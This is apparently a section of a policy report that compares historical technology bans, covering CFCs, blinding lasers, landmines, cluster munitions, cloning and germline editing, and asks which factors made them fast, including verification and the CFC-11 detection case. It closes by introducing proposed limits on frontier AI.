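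A rise after 1987 could have had other causes, such as a general growth in chemical research. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. She chose these from a list of hazardous air pollutants that includes benzene and formaldehyde, and kept the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes. Her main estimate, a difference-in-differences, is the change in the substitutes' average count after 1987 minus the change for these 28.

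Before the treaty, an average of 5.4 patents a year mentioned each substitute. From 1988 to 1992, the average was about 21 a year higher than the comparison predicted, a rise of almost 400 per cent. Articles increased by about 13 a year from a base of about two, a rise of more than 500 per cent. The increase became statistically clear in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles. Patents mentioning HFC-134a, the chemical in Pielke's example, went from about one a year to about 30.

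This method counts a patent several times if it mentions several substitutes, as many do. Dugoua therefore also used the synthetic control method, which treated the 14 chemicals as one and compared them with a mix of pollutants weighted to match their record up to 1985. This gives smaller increases of about 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles. Both methods show a large effect, but its size is quite uncertain.

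Dugoua also looked for signs that companies had kept inventions secret before the treaty. A company with a finished invention would have hurried to patent it after the signing, before a competitor did, but monthly applications rose only gradually after September 1987. Firms with no earlier patents on these chemicals filed 43 per cent of the later ones, so the work did not come only from companies with a head start. However, DuPont and its American competitor Allied applied for some influential patents within weeks of the signing, so they probably had an early lead in a few technologies.

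### What the patent counts cannot separate

Dugoua's estimates combine the effects of the protocol's signing, its ratification, the stricter rules of 1990 and 1992, and the national laws that put them into practice. Her comparison chemicals had nothing to do with ozone, so news that affected only the CFC industry would also look like an effect of the treaty. The most important example is the scientific report of March 1988 that led DuPont to abandon CFCs.

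She checked one rival explanation, pressure from consumers. Patents rose just as sharply for six substitutes with purely industrial uses, such as cleaning precision parts, which shoppers would never notice. The science may still have convinced companies that regulation was coming with or without a treaty. But patenting stayed flat for two years after scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, which suggests that alarming science was not enough by itself.

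Another weakness is that her list of chemicals may favour those that were about to attract research. Most of it comes from a report written fifteen months after the treaty, when companies had already begun to choose their favourites. A patent that mentions a chemical may also concern an asthma inhaler, or may never lead to a product. The counts are good evidence of when research grew, and support Parson on that point, but they are weaker evidence of when a working replacement reached the market.

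### How a first cut can make the next one cheaper

Dugoua reconciles her results with Barrett's theory by dropping the assumption that costs stay fixed. Some early reductions in CFCs were easy because factories could recycle them or waste less, and a few uses had simple alternatives. A full phase-out was much harder, since refrigerators and air conditioners needed new chemicals. Governments could therefore agree on a 50 per cent cut in 1987 but not on a ban. Once the cut was binding, companies had a reason to research substitutes, and by 1990 a complete phase-out looked affordable.

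In the ten-country example, if research by the treaty's first three members lowered the cost of cutting from 2.5 to 0.5, all ten countries would cut for their own benefit.

When the United States banned CFC sprays in the 1970s, pump sprays and roll-on deodorants already existed, so the ban cost little and the country could adopt it without waiting for others. Dugoua finds no rise in patents or articles on her 14 chemicals in those years. Barrett's theory fits that ban well. The later cuts seem less likely to have been as cheap, because no government had imposed comparable limits on refrigeration or solvents before 1987.

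### Methyl bromide

A binding rule does not always produce an acceptable replacement on time. Farmers use methyl bromide, a toxic gas, to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Its bromine destroys ozone. The parties to the Montreal Protocol added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992, when the United States proposed that developed countries stop using it by 2000. Other governments wanted more time, and France and Israel, which had large producers, opposed strict limits. The parties settled for a freeze starting in 1995.

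A lack of alternatives was not the main obstacle to phasing out methyl bromide. In 1994 the protocol's expert committee concluded that viable alternatives existed for more than 90 per cent of the methyl bromide used in 1991. Manufacturers and many users attacked the report. In 1995 the parties agreed on gradual cuts but allowed exemptions for "critical agricultural uses". They eventually set a 2005 deadline for developed countries. In 2003 the United States threatened to leave the treaty over the issue. American growers continued to receive exemptions after the deadline.

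The test for an exemption was looser for methyl bromide than it had been for CFCs. A country could keep using CFCs only where they were essential to health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, it could argue that growers had no economically feasible alternative and that losing the gas would disrupt their market. An alternative that worked in the field could therefore fail the test because it made strawberries less profitable to grow.

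The treaty and its trade restrictions were the same for CFCs and methyl bromide, so neither can explain the difference. DuPont and its rivals expected to profit from replacing CFCs, whereas the companies that made methyl bromide had no plans to sell a substitute. The users also differed. About half of the methyl bromide used in the United States went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries, whose growers had a lot to lose and strong support from the US Department of Agriculture. One comparison can't show whether the difference in producers or in users mattered more. The exemptions probably also weakened the incentive to innovate, since growers who expected to keep using methyl bromide had less reason to pay for an alternative.

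### What counts as an available substitute

The dates of the CFC rules fit better if a substitute counts as "available" once producers and users expect that, by the time a limit takes effect, they will be able to get most of what the technology gave them at a price they can afford. By 1987 enough of them believed this about a 50 per cent cut, and by 1990 about a phase-out. Chemists already knew of several substitutes by the mid-1970s, so if that were enough, we would expect governments to have acted ten years earlier. We would also expect no treaty in 1987 if customers had to be able to buy a working replacement first, because much of the refrigeration industry still had none.

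Better management of existing supplies can take the place of a new product. Fire services and companies used only a small part of their halons, the ozone-depleting chemicals in fire extinguishers, to put out fires. They avoided unnecessary releases and managed existing stocks, which allowed developed countries to end production before chemical alternatives were fully on the market. Some bans also don't depend on new research, because alternatives already exist. Armies already had guns and dazzling lasers when they gave up blinding lasers.

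Expectations are harder to measure than products, and they depend partly on politics. DuPont assessed the alternatives the same way in 1979 and 1986, but people drew opposite conclusions because regulation had become more likely. Using substitutes to predict the speed of a ban therefore requires evidence of what producers and users said and invested before the rule was agreed. Otherwise every successful ban will seem to have had a substitute waiting. In 1992 that evidence would have suggested a delay for methyl bromide, because its makers were not preparing a replacement and American growers were already fighting the phase-out.

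## Does a quick ban need verification?

Even when a government could easily give up a technology, it may refuse a ban because it suspects that others will cheat. Negotiators then have to agree on how to verify compliance as well as on the ban itself, and verification can be harder to agree on. The treaties on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions have no inspectorate. Whether other bans can do without one depends mainly on how much a country could gain by violating them in secret.

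### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons. A state could prove its good faith by letting inspectors go anywhere. If inspections had no other effect, two rivals could always find a deal that left both better off than an arms race, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors would notice cheating at once.

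But inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with the ban. A team that visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also sees how to attack it. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, the rivals go on arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. States avoid it when they can check compliance with spies and satellites, without the other side's help.

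The first example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office in charge of concealing the programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

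Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. The same governments reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, partly because a factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused them because it feared they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

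The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on intermediate-range missiles in talks from 1980 to 1983, then succeeded in 1987. The missiles were on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union rejected this, and American officials later decided they couldn't accept such inspections either. In the second round, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

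The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is important. But they all involved governments that saw each other as serious threats, so they are weaker evidence about bans on weapons of marginal value. Coe and Vaynman also set out to explain whether states reach a deal, not how long they take.

### When civilian and military versions look alike

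In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined which technologies make the trade-off worst. They considered how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. They classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, which produced 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time.

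| Civilian and military versions | Range of uses | Cases | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of checks |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, laser weapons | Many limits, with few or no inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Some agreements, either narrow or closely inspected |
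| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | **Almost none** |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". It includes space technology since 1970, when spacecraft became able to dock with satellites to repair or sabotage them. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was harmless but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about other American activities in space.

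Nuclear technology is just as hard to classify from outside, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Most states have nevertheless accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the technology's isolation, which means that inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's army.

The two studies differ over why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in 1972 after failing to agree on a freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, since the Soviet Union now kept its missiles in hardened silos and launched spacecraft from large, well-known sites. Both changes happened in the same few years, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

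States agreed on one treaty in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which shows that governments can agree on a ban quickly if they leave out verification. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention in favour of their theory because its verification problems left it badly flawed, which is reasonable if the question is whether a ban works.

### Three bans without inspectors

The bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions are the best evidence that verification is unnecessary. Parties to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties report each year on their stocks and their progress in destroying them. Campaigners publish their own annual surveys, using news reports, hospital records and visits to affected areas. Governments find it hard to hide the use of these weapons because the weapons leave victims and fragments behind.

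CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?* reports that by 2017, 41 of the more than 50 countries that once made landmines had stopped, as had 18 of the 34 that once made cluster munitions. Some of these countries never joined the treaties. Argentina stopped making cluster munitions without signing the ban, and the last American manufacturer announced in 2016 that it would stop. CSIS acknowledges that it is hard to prove the treaties caused these changes.

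Observers are much better at detecting the use of a banned weapon than a hidden stock of it. A government could keep banned mines in a depot for years without being noticed, but it would gain little until it laid them, and then it would probably be detected. Inspectors also could not have prevented the five recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty, which were public.

Scharre and Lamberth likewise think that states can often rely on their own intelligence services, but that weapons a state can develop in secret, such as chemical or nuclear weapons, may need a formal verification system.

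### How much a hidden violator could gain

Secrecy matters most when a small violation can change the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. A few extra warheads make little difference when rivals have a hundred each, but they could be decisive when everyone else has none.

Their model can give rough estimates of this. Suppose a deal is worth 20 more to a state than no deal. A year of secret weapons work costs 1 and has a one-in-ten chance of success. Success always ends the deal, because the new weapon becomes known. If the work fails that year, the deal ends only if rivals detect the attempt.

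If the finished weapon is worth 20, a year of cheating brings an expected gain of 1, which is a tenth of 20, minus a cost of 1. The expected loss is at least 2, because of the chance that success will end the deal, so the state has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. If the weapon is worth 100, the expected gain rises to 9, and cheating is unprofitable only if rivals have at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If it is worth 200, they need a 94 per cent chance.

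No army could expect to win a war with a secret supply of blinding lasers, landmines or cluster munitions, but a secret supply of nuclear weapons might be enough. Other countries also have more time to respond if a violation takes years to produce an advantage. A ban therefore needs strong checks when one violator could gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed. Negotiators have to judge this in advance, and they may be wrong.

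### Biological and chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states keep them. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, in a separate treaty. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after advisers told him that they were unpredictable and of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in March 1971, and negotiators finished the text six months later.

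| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Start of talks | July 1969, with a British draft | March 1980, with a UN-backed working group |
| Text finished | September 1971 | September 1992 |
| Length of talks | About 26 months | **About 12½ years** |
| Opened for signature | April 1972 | January 1993 |
| Entry into force | March 1975 | April 1997 |
| Checks | Complaints to the UN Security Council | Declarations, routine inspections and inspections on demand |

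Under the biological convention, a party that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

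Inspectors might not have found the programme either, because a factory can use the same equipment to grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. Still, the Soviet Union evidently saw far more value in these weapons than Nixon's advisers had.

Negotiators on chemical weapons spent much of the 1980s arguing about inspections. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets. Under the final treaty, inspectors visit declared weapons sites and civilian plants that handle relevant chemicals. Gupta and colleagues compare this monitoring of legal activities to a protective layer around the prohibition. Any party can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, though the host country may shield unrelated secrets.

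By July 2023, inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that member states had declared. They have been less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria, for example, joined in 2013 but gave an incomplete account of its stocks and used chemical weapons again.

The two treaties suggest that verification can add as much as ten years to a negotiation. That is probably an overestimate, because the chemical talks were harder in other ways. The superpowers each had tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, relations between them were poor in the early 1980s, and Iraq was using gas against Iran. The missile treaty of 1987 also had inspections, and it took only about two years to negotiate after talks resumed in 1985.

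Leaving verification until later did not work for biological weapons. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection system in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The convention still has no inspectorate.

### How air measurements exposed illegal CFC-11

Outsiders can check compliance with some bans without entering a violator's territory. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own CFC production, and scientists can compare those reports with measurements of the air because the gases spread through the atmosphere. CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in insulating foam, is the best example.

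Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in the gas's atmospheric concentration slowed by about half after 2012. The concentration had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, and scientists had expected it to fall faster as old foam ran out of gas. The researchers calculated that annual emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

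The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which pointed to a northern source. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 now also tended to contain more of other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues considered two innocent explanations. Changes in air circulation could account for at most half of the apparent increase. Leaks from old foam could explain it only if the leakage rate had doubled in fifteen years, which seemed improbable. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 in secret.

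Hawaii was too far away for measurements there to locate the source. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with computer models of how the wind carries pollution. According to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than before the rise, and came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. The increase was roughly half of the global rise. Rigby and colleagues found no comparable rise elsewhere, but many parts of the world had no suitable monitoring station.

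Air measurements could identify provinces but not factories. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* supplied some of the missing detail by reporting that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas. HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that China's environment ministry disputed the scientists' findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties. The authorities also closed some illegal production sites.

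Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes a year, according to NOAA (2021). Emissions from eastern China returned to their earlier level or slightly below. CIRES described the episode as the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol, and Montzka said the treaty appeared to have passed "a major test".

Outside checks worked here partly because the Chinese government had little reason to protect the violators. The profits went to companies, and China had promised to end production. The five or six years between the start of the rise and its publication were also a tolerable delay, because the extra gas slowed the ozone layer's recovery without doing sudden harm. A delay that long would be far more dangerous with a weapon that could decide a war. Even the CFC-11 violation will have lasting effects, since foam and other products in eastern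 China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more of the gas than before the rise, and much of it will eventually leak out.

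## Which factors predicted speed across the six cases

Six conditions could explain why governments ban some technologies quickly: verifiability, available substitutes, a concentrated industry, salience (how present and vivid a threat is to the public and officials), a clear boundary and freedom from a veto. If any one of them decided speed, it should be present in the four cases that produced a global ban and absent in the other two, human cloning and germline editing.

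### Rating the conditions at the start

The ratings describe each case when negotiations began, because a successful ban makes the earlier conditions look better than they were. CFC substitutes seem inevitable now, but in 1985 the companies had shelved them. Governments never negotiated on germline editing, so its ratings use March 2019, when a group of scientists called for a moratorium. Each factor has its own rule for a Yes:

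- Substitutes: producers and users expected to get most of what the technology gave them in another way, at an affordable price, by the time a limit took effect.
- Concentrated industry: fewer than twenty companies made most of the world's supply.
- Verifiability: outsiders could discover the most harmful violations without official inspections.
- Salience: the harm had drawn heavy public attention in many countries during the previous two years.
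- Clear boundary: governments broadly agreed which products or acts the rule should cover.
- Freedom from a veto: willing states could adopt a worthwhile treaty over any one government's objection.

"Partly" means that a condition held only for some uses, countries or violations. The last three rows give the outcomes.

| | CFCs | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Human cloning | Germline editing |
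|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of rating | May 1985 | January 1995 | October 1996 | February 2007 | December 2001 | March 2019 |
| Substitutes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Concentrated industry | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Verifiability | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Salience | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear boundary | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
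| Freedom from a veto | Partly | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No talks |
| Speed | 28 months | 9 months | 11 months | 15 months | No treaty after 39 months | No talks |
| Major producers or users covered | All | Most, including China and the United States | Many, but not China, Russia or the United States | Many, but not China, Russia or the United States | No global ban | No global ban |
| Durability | Tightened repeatedly; one large violation known | No known use in war | Five withdrawals | One withdrawal | No global ban | No global ban |

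### One factor fits, perhaps by accident

Germline editing is the strongest evidence against the idea that having substitutes predicts a fast ban. IVF already met most of the medical need, yet governments never opened talks. By contrast, CFC producers in 1985 could replace the gas in sprays but not in refrigerators. If Pielke's argument in Dialogue Earth is right, the CFC rating for substitutes could rise to Yes, but germline editing would still be rated Yes and have no treaty.

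Concentrated production does not predict speed in every case, because landmines were banned quickly even though more than 50 countries had made them. It fits CFCs better. *What does it take to ban a thing?*, a forum post about past bans, quotes an estimate that eighteen companies made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s. The "Yes" for laser weapons is weak evidence that concentration matters, because hardly anyone was selling them yet.

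Cloning is the main evidence against the idea that public attention makes bans arrive faster. Dolly the sheep was world news and every UN member opposed cloning a child, but there is still no treaty. The CFC ban is also hard to explain by public attention, because governments agreed to negotiate before they heard about the ozone hole.

The cluster munitions talks began without a clear boundary between banned and permitted weapons, but states could settle one by bargaining over the weight and number of bomblets. Delegates arguing about the moral status of an embryo had no similar way to compromise, so the kind of disagreement may affect speed more than whether states disagree at all.

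The laser ban is the strongest evidence against freedom from a veto as a predictor of speed, because it was the fastest of the four bans and came from a forum that worked by consensus. According to United Nations records from 2006, the parties to the CCW had never taken a decision by vote. Under the same rule, delegates in Vienna in October 1995 adopted the laser ban, but the talks on landmines collapsed (Human Rights Watch, 2005). The cloning negotiations allowed majority voting but produced no treaty. CFCs are rated "Partly" because a treaty without the United States or the European Community would have achieved little.

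Verifiability is the only factor that separates the quick cases from the slow ones. Cluster munitions and human cloning have identical ratings on every other factor, but the history of the cloning talks doesn't support attributing the whole difference in speed to verifiability. Delegates split over research on embryos, and no delegation is known to have offered its vote in return for inspections.

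A combination of two factors looks more promising: talks should stall when a government prefers no rule and can block one. This explains why the landmine ban moved quickly once its supporters took the talks outside the CCW. But in January 1995 the United States opposed a laser protocol and could block it, so this combination would have predicted failure nine months before the ban.

### Three stalled attempts

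Most of the six cases ended in a ban, so a condition they share could look like a cause even if it isn't one. Three attempts that stalled help check for this error.

Limits on anti-vehicle mines looked promising when talks began in 2001. The proposal would have let armies keep the mines, and anyone who dug one up could test it with a metal detector, so the attempt was rated Yes for substitutes and verifiability. But salience was low, and any state could block an agreement.

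The states also never agreed on how severe the harm was, whether undetectable mines were much more useful than detectable ones, or whether the proposed rules would help, according to *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons*, a briefing by the British campaign group Article 36. The German research institute SWP (2006) reported that opponents of the rules considered even undetectable, long-lasting mines legitimate for protecting troops, infrastructure and borders. Canada thought the reduced risk to civilians outweighed any loss of military usefulness, according to United Nations records.

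In December 2005 an official from the United States, a sponsor of the proposal on anti-vehicle mines, complained that it was "not credible to say there is a problem but then do perpetual negotiations" (*Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters*, Arms Control Today). A decade after the talks failed, a demining centre in Geneva still knew of no specific international action on these mines (GICHD 2016). This case is the strongest evidence that verifiability does not produce a quick ban by itself.

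Together, the factors explain methyl bromide less well. When the United States proposed a phase-out in 1992, the pesticide's ratings would have been much like those for CFCs. It was a single named chemical with only a few large producers, under the same treaty, and the ozone layer was a more familiar worry than in 1985. Yet exemptions kept American growers supplied after the 2005 deadline. *Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide* (Gareau, 2015) treats the delay as a warning about what happens when profit and politics come before precaution. The concentration factor misses this difference because it measures the number of producers, not whether they expect to gain or lose from a ban.

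Autonomous weapons had almost none of the conditions that favour a quick ban when the CCW's expert group first met in 2017. Governments disagreed about what to ban, many companies could supply the technology, outsiders could not tell whether a drone was choosing its own targets, and any single state could block an agreement. Each of the six factors, except perhaps salience, would have predicted a delay, so this case doesn't help show which of them best predicts speed.

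### Forty-four earlier attempts to limit weapons

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty. They give the type of rule, the motive and the result for each, which allows a rough count.

An attempt counts here as a success if the source calls it successful, even with a qualifier such as "largely" or "generally". It counts as a failure if the source calls it failed, unsuccessful or short-lived, or reports only that it collapsed. This gives 24 successes and 10 failures. The count leaves out three ancient rules because nobody knows whether they worked. Another seven attempts fall in between, including the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which succeeded during the Cold War and collapsed later.

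| Kind of attempt | Successes | Failures | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright bans, including unwritten norms and bans on spreading a weapon | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Partial limits on numbers, ownership, testing or manner of use | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Motive: unnecessary suffering, but not harm to civilians | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Motive: harm to civilians, but not unnecessary suffering | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Only the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia involved | 3 | 0 | 2 |

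The first two rows cover every attempt with a known result, and the other three regroup some of them. Outright bans did much better than partial limits, even if every in-between case is counted as a failure. The 1980 restrictions on landmines are among the failures, while the 1997 ban is among the successes. This supports the value of a clear boundary, though Scharre and Lamberth argue for simple rules and the results column is based on their own judgements.

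The last row is relevant to concentration. None of the five arrangements between the two superpowers failed outright, but two of them later collapsed. A small group can agree more easily than a large one, but each departure does more damage.

Bans on weapons that harm civilians have a poor record, although the victims of these weapons attract the most sympathy. All five failures came before the campaigns of the 1990s. They include limits on bombing cities and on submarine warfare, and armed forces found both practices too useful to give up in a major war.

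The four successes that rested on informal or unspoken agreements need particular caution, because historians can find failed treaties in the archives but may find no trace of an unspoken understanding that failed. The list also omits how long negotiations took, so it is evidence about which limits hold rather than which ones come quickly.

### How long other treaties took

Researchers have measured negotiating time directly, though seldom for bans. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a database of 170 agreements because so little systematic evidence existed. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) analysed 168 of them and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks took longer on security agreements but less time on other subjects. The landmine and cluster munitions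 bans fit this result, since individual governments launched both.

Trade talks offer the clearest evidence on how the number of participants affects speed. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average, the same as the CFC talks. They estimated that doubling the number of countries makes unfinished talks about 36 per cent less likely to end in a deal at any given moment, and that including countries from more than one region halves the likelihood. Global trade talks also took longer with more participants. The 1947 round took six months with 23 participants, and the round that ended in 1994 took 91 months with 123.

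The weapons bans don't fit the pattern of talks taking longer when more states are involved. Eighty-nine states adopted the landmine treaty after eleven months, probably because only states that already wanted a ban participated fully. Adding participants slows talks when each has something different to protect.

Agreements with an expiry date also seem to be negotiated faster. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) examined a random sample of agreements on various subjects and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. Governments bargain harder over terms that may bind them permanently. All four global bans are open-ended, so this can't explain the differences between them. The proposed moratorium on germline editing had an end date, but that didn't persuade governments to support it.

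Once adopted, the ban treaties did not enter into force unusually quickly. According to Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, half of 21 agreements mostly unrelated to intellectual property entered into force within about 22 months. The CFC and landmine treaties took less time, and the other two took longer.

Like the six cases, these samples contain mainly completed agreements, so they show what made successful talks longer or shorter but little about why other talks failed.

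### What six cases cannot show

Six factors, each with three possible ratings, can combine in 729 ways, but the comparison has only six cases, so many different explanations will fit equally well. A seventh case could overturn any of them, as anti-vehicle mines overturned the explanation based on verifiability.

The six cases are not fully independent either. Landmines and cluster munitions differ on only one factor, and campaigners and diplomats deliberately copied the landmine treaty when they made the one on cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth think the landmine ban probably made the later one possible. The two slow cases both concern human embryos, while the four quick ones concern weapons or industrial chemicals. Anything peculiar to the politics of embryos could therefore be mistaken for a general cause of delay.

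Small choices also change the ratings. Measuring the CFC case from December 1986 instead would change salience from No to Yes, because the ozone hole was famous by then. Salience would then be at least partly present in every quick case, but it would still fail as a predictor because of cloning. A rater who put less trust in generals' judgment would give landmines a full Yes for substitutes. Choosing dates and rules before looking at the results reduces this problem but can't eliminate it when the rater already knows how the cases ended.

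### Speed, coverage and strictness

The fastest ban, on blinding lasers, also covers China and the United States, so a quick ban can still include major powers. Negotiators achieved both by making the rule narrow. The landmine and cluster munitions bans were quick and strict but left out the largest military powers. The CFC treaty eventually became both strict and universal, but it took longer to negotiate and at first required only a 50 per cent cut.

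*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) recommends the cluster munitions model for autonomous weapons: a shared goal, a deadline, voting and a role for campaigners. The paper accepts that such a treaty would not immediately bind the leading military powers, but expects its standards to spread. The standards of the landmine treaty did spread to some extent, as the United States stopped making landmines for many years without joining it. However, Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions extensively.

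Adopting a strict treaty first can also make a broader one harder to reach. When the CCW considered its weaker protocol on cluster munitions in 2011, 76 of its 119 members had already joined the strict treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol*. Many of them helped defeat the protocol, so the countries with the largest stocks remained under no specific limit.

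The ozone treaty did the opposite, starting with a broad but weak rule and tightening it later. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* describes a procedure that made this easier. The parties can bring forward the phase-out dates for chemicals already covered without another round of ratification, and the changes take effect within six months. They had used the procedure six times when the article appeared. It works only if the parties want faster phase-outs, as they did for CFCs once companies had replacements to sell.

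### Starting, finishing and keeping a ban

The six factors may work better as explanations of separate stages. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) studied ten arms control treaties and interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts. Bennett found that most successful treaties followed a disaster or an urgent threat, but officials had often spent years preparing definitions and drafts before they could use them. Salience therefore seems to matter most for starting talks. The war in Lebanon prompted talks on cluster munitions, though the CFC talks show that patient diplomats can sometimes start without a crisis.

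Once talks begin, the choice of forum, the chair's skill and the negotiators' willingness to narrow the text matter more. Bennett found that rules about behaviour are easier to agree on than limits on quantities, and that plans for inspections make an agreement harder to conclude. Governments often leave inspections out. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 arms control agreements reached between 1817 and 2021 had no oversight of any kind.

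Bennett also found that inspections help a treaty hold, so the same provision can delay a ban and later protect it. Wan and colleagues say inspections require mutual trust between rivals at a time when both feel vulnerable, while Bennett thinks trust helps but a treaty can rest on self-interest alone. The missile treaty of 1987 seems to fit Bennett's view better, since two governments that distrusted each other accepted inspectors on their territory.

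Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies respect limits in wartime mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind. Germany used gas in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with it. This helps explain why leaving out the major powers speeds up a negotiation but weakens the resulting ban. Poland and Lithuania had promised to give up landmines whatever Russia did, but both left the treaty once they feared an invasion. Bennett uses the term "re-strategisation" for cases where a weapon regains enough military value to outweigh the humanitarian reasons for giving it up. The laser ban has not yet been tested by such a change.

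## What limits on frontier AI would cost, and who would bear the cost

Proposals to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the work of building stronger ones, range from a pause of a few weeks to a ban that could last decades. A short pause would delay a company's work, whereas a long ban would take away the future products its investors are paying for. Negotiators made the laser ban easy to accept by narrowing it until states gave up little. Governments could narrow limits on AI in the same way, so the cost depends on which limit they choose.

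### Four kinds of limit

The most far-reaching proposal is a ban on superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would put the ban into effect, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

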